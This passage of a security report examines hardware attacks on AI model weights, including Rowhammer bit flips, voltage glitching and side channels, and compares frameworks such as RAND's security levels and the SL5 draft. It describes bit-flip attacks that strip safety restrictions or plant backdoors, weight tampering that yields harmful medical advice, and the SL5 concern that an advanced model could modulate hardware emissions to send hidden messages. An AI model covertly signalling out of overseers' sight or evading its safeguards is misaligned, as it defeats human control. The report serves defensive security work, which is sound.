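
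The failures to flip bits on the A100 and A30 are only moderately reassuring. The A100 test used GPUHammer's weaker method, which found 22 flips in the parts of the A6000 where GPUThor later found 57,247. The A30 test used the stronger method but covered only one gigabyte of memory. Other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2, the type of memory in the A30, after about 20,000 accesses on laboratory test equipment. According to *GPUBreach*, Nvidia's notice suggests that its Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected.

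Newer accelerators have better protection. HBM3 has error correction inside the memory chips, and Nvidia's server GPUs since the A100 can stop only the program that hits a memory error instead of the whole card. Neither feature would necessarily catch three bit flips at once. Stronger error correction and memory that counts the accesses to every row would help, but both take up memory or slow it down.

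Attackers may be able to corrupt a model's weights without hammering HBM, because the weights usually pass through the server's ordinary memory first. Researchers have caused Rowhammer flips in current DDR5 memory despite its error correction. If a bit flipped there before the server loaded the model onto the accelerator, the wrong value would be written to HBM as normal data, and the accelerator's ECC would not detect the error.

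### Making a chatbot give dangerous answers

Random damage usually makes a model produce nonsense, which its operator would probably notice. Targeted changes can be more dangerous. Lin and colleagues cite *PrisonBreak*, which removed language models' safety restrictions with at most 25 bit flips, and another attack that planted a backdoor in a neural network with one.

In October 2026, Eclypsium, a hardware and firmware security company, demonstrated hardware attacks that change chatbots' answers. CNN covered the work in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人*, from the Taiwanese site yam News (2026), describes two examples. In one, Eclypsium altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, the altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead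 of seeking care immediately.

Eclypsium said the attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it. The company used an Nvidia platform but said the problem also affects other hardware. Two independent hardware experts endorsed the findings, and Eclypsium briefed the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) adds that such changes could bypass a model's safeguards.

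The demonstration is good evidence that changed weights can produce believable but harmful answers, but weaker evidence about how easily someone could change a frontier model, because yam News describes the access only as remote and does not name the models. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks them. An attacker would therefore have to get past that protection, and someone who can write to the memory that holds the weights can often read them as well.

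Keeping weights secret also helps protect their integrity. To plan a precise change, an attacker has to find out which weights affect the answer, which is much easier with a copy of the model. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but an attacker targeting a closed model would have to read the weights first or settle for cruder damage.

An operator can also detect changed weights by comparing them with the original file. At the MI355X's peak memory speed, reading the 205 gigabytes on each GPU in AMD's Kimi K3 test would take about 26 milliseconds. Calculating a checksum would take longer, but an operator could still do it regularly. Reloading the model would repair the damage, and other servers running the same model would be unaffected. These checks don't help if the attacker has changed the GPU's code or controls the program that does the checking.

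### Glitching the voltage to open a hardware lock

Some fault attacks target a chip's built-in restrictions. In November 2026, a researcher called Kate published an attack on the Nvidia CMP 170HX, a card for mining cryptocurrency. *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the card contains the same GA100 chip as the A100 data-center GPU, but Nvidia disables many of the chip's features at the factory. The settings are stored in 16,384 electronic fuses, some of which users can't change with ordinary commands.

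Kate attached two wires and a small controller board that briefly disturbed the chip's voltage as the card started up. A disturbance at the right moment made the chip misread its protection settings, and she could then enter new ones. Finding that moment took 1 to 48 hours of repeated restarts. Nine of the ten cards she examined had 80 gigabytes of working memory, of which Nvidia had made only 8 available. In one test, an unlocked card was about 18 percent faster than a real A100.

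Nobody stole a model in this experiment, and the attack takes place during startup, before the GPU has loaded any weights. But an accelerator also relies on hardware locks for security, for example to protect its attestation keys. If a glitch could open those locks, a modified GPU might pass as trustworthy and receive a model's decryption key. Kate did not demonstrate that, and a thief would need many hours alone with the card. Someone handling the hardware before delivery would have a better chance than a technician in a guarded data hall.

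### When a flipped bit leads to theft

A fault that gives an attacker control of the machine threatens secrecy as well as integrity. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues used such access to copy the weights of language models with about 7 billion parameters while another program was running them. Copying about 16 gigabytes of weights took roughly a minute and a half. The copied data contained the exact weights, though the researchers used it only to identify each model's family, which they did reliably.

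At the same speed, copying 205 gigabytes from each of the eight GPUs in AMD's Kimi K3 test would take about 19 minutes if the attacker could read all eight at once. Root access to that one server might be enough, since its GPUs together hold the whole model. If the model ran on the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends, the attacker would probably have to take over several servers.

#### Leaking bits through flips

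Rowhammer can also reveal data without giving the attacker control. A memory cell is more likely to flip when nearby cells hold certain bit patterns. An attacker can place their own data beside a secret, hammer the memory, and infer the secret bits from which of their own bits flip.

In *DeepSteal* (2022), Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues used this effect to steal some of the bits of image classifiers' weights from a computer's ordinary memory. They then trained substitute models whose weights had to agree with those bits. The best substitutes reached more than 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

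Lin and colleagues found the same dependence on neighbouring data in the A6000's memory, and suggested that attackers could use it to leak secrets from GPUs. But like power analysis, this method scales poorly, because the attacker has to infer the bits a few at a time. The substitute also needs training, which took little compute for a small image classifier but would take a lot for a frontier model. Rewriting a page table is far more useful to a thief because it gives direct access to all the memory.

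#### Is this more plausible than using emissions?

Rowhammer is the more plausible of the two routes if it can be made to work on HBM or if the attacker can use the server's ordinary memory instead. The attack runs entirely in software, so the attacker needs no probe or antenna and doesn't have to enter the building. GPUBreach copied billions of real weights from a running language model, while Kraken's antenna correctly identified only one weight.

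All of these GPU attacks require the attacker's own code to run on the card, and the main obstacle is getting it onto the right machine. A frontier developer is unlikely to rent space on the machines that run its models to strangers, so the attacker would have to compromise something already there, such as a monitoring tool or a low-privilege account. An attacker who compromised the program that runs the model could read the weights without flipping any bits, so Rowhammer is most useful to someone who has got into the server but can't yet reach the model.

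Confidential computing can make such a foothold less useful, because each GPU then serves only one protected virtual machine. But its effect on these attacks is uncertain, and *GPUBreach* lists it as untested.

An intruder who needs more privileges could also look for an ordinary software flaw, which is probably easier on most servers and doesn't depend on the type of memory. But developers can fix such flaws with an update, whereas someone has to replace memory that is vulnerable to Rowhammer. The cheapest defence against Rowhammer is to keep untrusted programs off any machine that holds the weights, which costs far less than shielding a data center against antennas.

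## How do security frameworks rank hardware side channels?

Much of the recent work on protecting model weights builds on a ranking of attacks that RAND published in 2024. In that ranking, side channels are a realistic tool only for states, and even states have many better options.

### RAND's ranking

The ranking appears in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024). They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government national security specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal the weights. Most had already worked in real attacks on other targets. A few were included because experts considered them likely or knew of secret examples.

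Nevo and colleagues also sorted attackers into five classes, each with a matching security level:

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
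| OC4 | State agency on a standard operation | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders have far less money than the criminal groups in their class, but they start with access to the company's systems.

The experts then estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each route. Scores run from 1, a chance of up to 20 percent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 percent, in steps of 20 percentage points. The table compares side channels with some of the other routes.

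| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Side channels, including emissions** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **3** |
| Tricking people into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed logins | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Compromised services or equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
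| Breaking physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For a leading state's top-priority operations, 29 of the 38 routes score higher than side channels. Only two score lower: deliberate backdoors in the systems that control access and a military takeover.

Under this scoring, defences against a route start at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on it. Exposed logins score 3 even for amateurs, so protection against them starts at SL1, while protection against bribery starts at SL3. Side channels score 1 for the first three classes of attacker and 2 for the fourth, so protection against them starts at SL4. Nevo and colleagues adjusted the lists of measures after further discussion with the experts, so they did not apply this rule mechanically.

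They did not include controls on emissions among their urgent priorities. They advised developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people read them, watch for insider threats, and hire outside experts to test their defences. They also recommended confidential computing, which they considered harder to introduce than the rest. They expected that developers could complete most of the list within about a year.

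### What the side-channel score means

Nevo and colleagues counted an attack as a success if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if the attacker needed other methods to finish the theft. Stealing an encryption key would count, so a score of 3 does not mean that a state has an even chance of extracting a whole model from hardware emissions. The score is therefore compatible with the laboratory evidence, in which side channels are far better at revealing keys than weights.

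The category is also very broad. An antenna outside a building gets the same score as a program that times another program's memory use on the same machine, although the two attacks require different access and different defences.

Each score is for an attack on an average technology company with only basic security. A developer that keeps other customers off its machines and guards its data halls should be harder to attack. But each score covers only one operation, and a state can try more than once. If one standard operation has a 30 percent chance of success, the middle of the range for a score of 2, the chance that at least one of five independent operations succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the leading states can each run more than 100 operations of this size a year.

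The attempts may not be independent, though. If a chip leaks too little to reveal its key, all five operations could fail for the same reason.

#### How much the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but gave very different answers about physical attacks, suppliers and spies. Nevo and colleagues single out side channels and access to a large stock of unknown software flaws as the two routes with especially wide disagreement. The experts also disagreed more about states than about amateurs and criminals, and states are the only attackers ranked as having a realistic chance of using side channels.

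The published scores are rough summaries of these opinions, not calculated averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. A one-point difference is therefore weak evidence that one route is easier than another. The gap between side channels and bribery is stronger evidence, because it is two or three points for every class from OC3 upwards.

The true risk could be higher than the score suggests. Many national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A ranking based on public cases will tend to miss such attacks.

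The scores also predate the interposer attacks on current server memory. Those attacks probably fit best under "penetration of physical hardware security", which has the same scores as side channels, including a 1 for insiders. Given the attacks, that 1 looks too low for a technician who also controls a server's software.

Distillation is an example of how quickly such scores can become outdated. Nevo and colleagues gave it a 2 for standard state operations and a 3 for top-priority ones, the same as side channels, and warned that the nature of the attack could change very rapidly. US accusations of industrial-scale distillation followed two years later. But distillation requires only customer accounts, so its spread is weak evidence about attacks that need equipment inside or near a data center.

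### The SL5 standard

Nevo and colleagues offered their security levels as guidance, not as a formal standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is now developing such a standard for the highest level. Its participants include security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data center operators.

The first draft (Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026) covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips, and adds them to an existing NIST catalogue of security controls. Side channels are more prominent in the draft than in RAND's urgent priorities because the draft covers only the strongest attackers.

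#### Rooms, racks and chips

The draft takes many of its physical rules from ICD 705, the US directive on secure rooms for sensitive intelligence. Any system with network access to the protected models would have to be inside a "Red Zone", an enclosure with continuous walls, floor and ceiling. Radio shielding would keep signals in, and separate power equipment would prevent anyone from studying the machines through the power line. The rules prohibit wireless devices and allow windows only where safety codes require them.

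Systems that process the weights would also need shielded racks. Thiergart and colleagues justify this second layer by noting that states can extract secrets from electromagnetic emissions, and that an advanced AI model might vary its hardware's emissions to send out hidden messages. The second reason holds even if nobody can recover weights from accidental emissions, because a deliberate signal can be much stronger and easier to decode.

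The draft also calls for accelerators that encrypt everything they send each other, resist physical tampering, and can stop the server from reading their memory. Current products do not meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, for example, rely on protected software on the server's processor to isolate their memory, and the interposer attacks have shown that someone with physical access can defeat that protection.

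#### Limits on outgoing data

The machines that use the weights would sit in isolated sections called Weight Enclaves, on a network with no outside connections. A developer could use the enclaves for research and internal work but not to run a public chatbot. Hardware at the boundary of each enclave would limit how much data could leave per second, so a thief who got past every other defence would still need an impractically long time to copy the weights out.

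The draft does not set a number for the limit. At 40 kilobits a second, stealing a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about ten years. But everyone using the enclave would share that limit, which allows only about ten pages of text every six seconds. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's reasoning from its answers, or by sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting a weaker model carry it out.

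Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. That could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, since the machines normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training.

The draft needs both these limits and the shielding, because the limits apply only to data that leaves over the network.

#### Protecting against sabotage as well as theft

The draft adopts only part of ICD 705, and which part depends on the threats a developer wants to stop. A developer could protect only against theft of weights and encryption keys, or also against sabotage, theft of research ideas and AI models acting against their developer. Thiergart and colleagues do not yet specify which ICD 705 rules each option would require.

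Shielding and data limits keep information in, but they don't stop someone from installing a tampered component or changing a weight. Other controls in the draft are more useful against sabotage, such as inspecting hardware, running only approved code on accelerators, and screening outside data before a model uses it.

RAND points out that research ideas can leak through visible screens as well as conversations. Soundproof walls and the restrictions on windows would therefore help protect those ideas, but they would do little to prevent the theft of a terabyte of weights.

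#### What the draft leaves open

Several of the unanswered questions concern emissions. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether racks need the full shielding in the NSA's specification, or whether each Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. These choices could greatly affect the cost.

The draft would also let a company's own security chief certify its secure rooms. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this would provide as much assurance as government accreditation. They are also unsure whether manufacturers will have suitable accelerators ready in time, or whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

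### Standards for other data centers

Most data centers follow more general standards, which give emissions little attention. The Foundation for American Innovation compared several widely used standards, including NIST's main catalogues of controls and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models. It found that current data-center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions outside classified settings.

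The same study found that existing standards do not adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, so emissions are not necessarily the most urgent gap. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as highly sensitive and tightening control of the networks that manage the machines. Both measures would help against remote intruders and insiders, who do not need to measure emissions.

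NIST began to address AI data centers specifically in July 2026, with the draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft lists threats without ranking them and mentions side channels three times, always briefly. Two mentions concern customers who share hardware, and the third concerns passwords leaking from the small controllers that administrators use to manage servers remotely. None concerns weights leaking through a chip's power draw or radio emissions.

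The draft's scope partly explains this. Guo and Tomlinson cover the computing systems and leave the building, its power and cooling, and the surrounding site to a separate NIST project, where rules on shielding could appear instead.

The draft says more about integrity. It warns that Rowhammer attacks on GPUs can make models much less accurate, and that faulty chips can silently produce wrong results. One solution it proposes is confidential computing, which Guo and Tomlinson say protects data even from the data center's operators. They do not discuss the interposer attacks, which require the kind of access an operator has.

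The draft is voluntary, and NIST accepted comments on it until 25 September. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, it could still become a requirement for federal contractors, as earlier NIST publications have.

### What AI companies have promised

AI companies also publish their own safety frameworks, which link a model's abilities to the level of security it should have. Whether hardware side channels matter depends largely on which attackers a company promises to stop. By RAND's scoring, a company that promises to stop only criminals has little reason to shield its server racks.

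In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticised earlier versions of two of these frameworks. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 is meant to stop individual professional hackers, and under RAND's rule it requires no defence against side channels or even bribery. OpenAI's framework contained no commitment to specific security measures, even for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

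Anthropic's 2025 security standard went further, but it excluded sophisticated and state-controlled insiders, who are among the people best placed to fit an interposer or hide a probe. Although the exclusion is worded in terms of people, not equipment, it removes some of the most plausible hardware attacks from the standard's scope.

Nevo argues that companies will probably spend too little on security if left to themselves. They would suffer only part of the harm if a state stole or sabotaged a model, and a company that spends heavily on protection may fall behind competitors that don't. The argument applies to security in general, but especially to expensive defences against attacks that nobody has publicly confirmed.

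### Calls for research on safer chips

IAPS gives side channels a higher priority than RAND does. It drew on 21 experts and named side channels as one of three neglected kinds of attack, along with tampering by suppliers and moving stolen weights out of the data center. It calls for governments to fund research on making AI chips leak less information, for example through programs like those of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

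The two rankings conflict less than they appear to because they use different criteria. RAND's scores estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, whereas IAPS looked for areas where defences are weak and no single company is responsible for improving them. A fairly unlikely attack can still deserve more research if hardly anyone is working on it.

Nevo also recommends public funding. The US government has kept some of its anti-tampering technology secret, and Nevo suggests releasing or licensing relevant technology so chipmakers can build it into ordinary products. He also proposes government-run test sites where researchers could measure the emissions of AI hardware and try to break into it.

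Such tests would address the biggest gap in the evidence, the lack of published results for data-center GPUs. Even a finding that the chips leak very little would be useful, because developers could then spend less on shielding.

### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Place of side channels | Treatment of integrity | When measures are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels (Nevo and colleagues) | Low for most attackers; defences start at SL4 | Outside the scope | About a year for most urgent measures; perhaps five years for the most advanced |
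| SL5 draft (Thiergart and colleagues) | Shielded rooms and racks required | Included; affects which room rules apply | Ready by 2028 or 2029 |
| NIST SP 800-239 draft (Guo and Tomlinson) | Brief mentions, no ranking | Included, with Rowhammer named | No date |
| Gap analysis (Foundation for American Innovation) | A gap in current standards | Included | No date for emission controls |
| Policy proposals (IAPS) | One of three neglected kinds of attack | Sabotage included | Preferably before construction |
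| National security sprint (Nevo) | A subject for research and testing | Included | Over the next two to three years |

### Should developers prepare now?

The main argument for acting now is that some defences take years to develop. Chipmakers have to include security features before they finalise a design, so a developer can't add them to accelerators it has already bought. IAPS similarly says that including security in a building from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

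Supporters of early action may want developers to prepare for SL5 rather than all work under its rules immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the aim as letting US companies switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. The institute expects that, without this preparation, AI will reach the point of automating AI research before SL5 is ready.

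Nevo likewise recommends developing the tools first and deciding later how widely to use them. He suggests starting with small pilot data centers that run models but do not train them. If a developer discovered after training that a model was unusually dangerous, it could move the model to one of these sites. Full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, so it makes sense to test the design on a small site first.

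RAND's estimates have also changed. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues considered it impossible to protect an internet-connected model from the strongest attackers, and thought some of the necessary measures might take five years. In August 2026, RAND proposed running models at restricted sites meant to reach SL5 with existing technology. This proposal weakens the claim that all SL5 protection requires years of research, although someone still has to design and build the sites.

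The opposing argument is that money and attention spent on emissions are not available for more likely threats. An example shows why the order of defenses matters. Suppose a state has a 90 percent chance of stealing the model by bribing an employee and a 50 percent chance of stealing it through a side channel. These figures roughly match RAND's scores for top-priority operations, but treating them as chances of stealing the model makes the side channel look much more effective than the evidence supports. If the state tries both and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 95 percent.

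| Situation | Bribery | Side channel | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new defences | 90 percent | 50 percent | 95 percent |
| Block the side channel only | 90 percent | 0 | 90 percent |
| Halve the chance of bribery only | 45 percent | 50 percent | 73 percent |
| Reduce bribery to 10 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent | 55 percent |
| Reduce bribery to 10 percent and block the side channel | 10 percent | 0 | 10 percent |

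Completely blocking the side channel reduces the risk by only 5 percentage points if the developer has not yet dealt with bribery, but by 45 points once it has. Shielding is therefore a poor first defence, but it could be valuable later if side channels are a workable route to the weights.

A large developer could probably afford both shielding and better protection against insiders, since MIRI estimates that enclosing racks would cost little compared with the machines inside. But experienced security staff may be harder to find than money, and every additional system needs people to inspect and maintain it.

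The argument about lead times is also stronger for chips than for shielding. Nobody can add tamper resistance or encrypted links to a finished accelerator, so developers that expect to need them by 2028 or 2029 have to ask manufacturers for them now. MIRI's enclosures are designed to fit around racks in an existing data center, so a developer could leave space for them and wait for tests on real data-center GPUs before deciding whether to install them.
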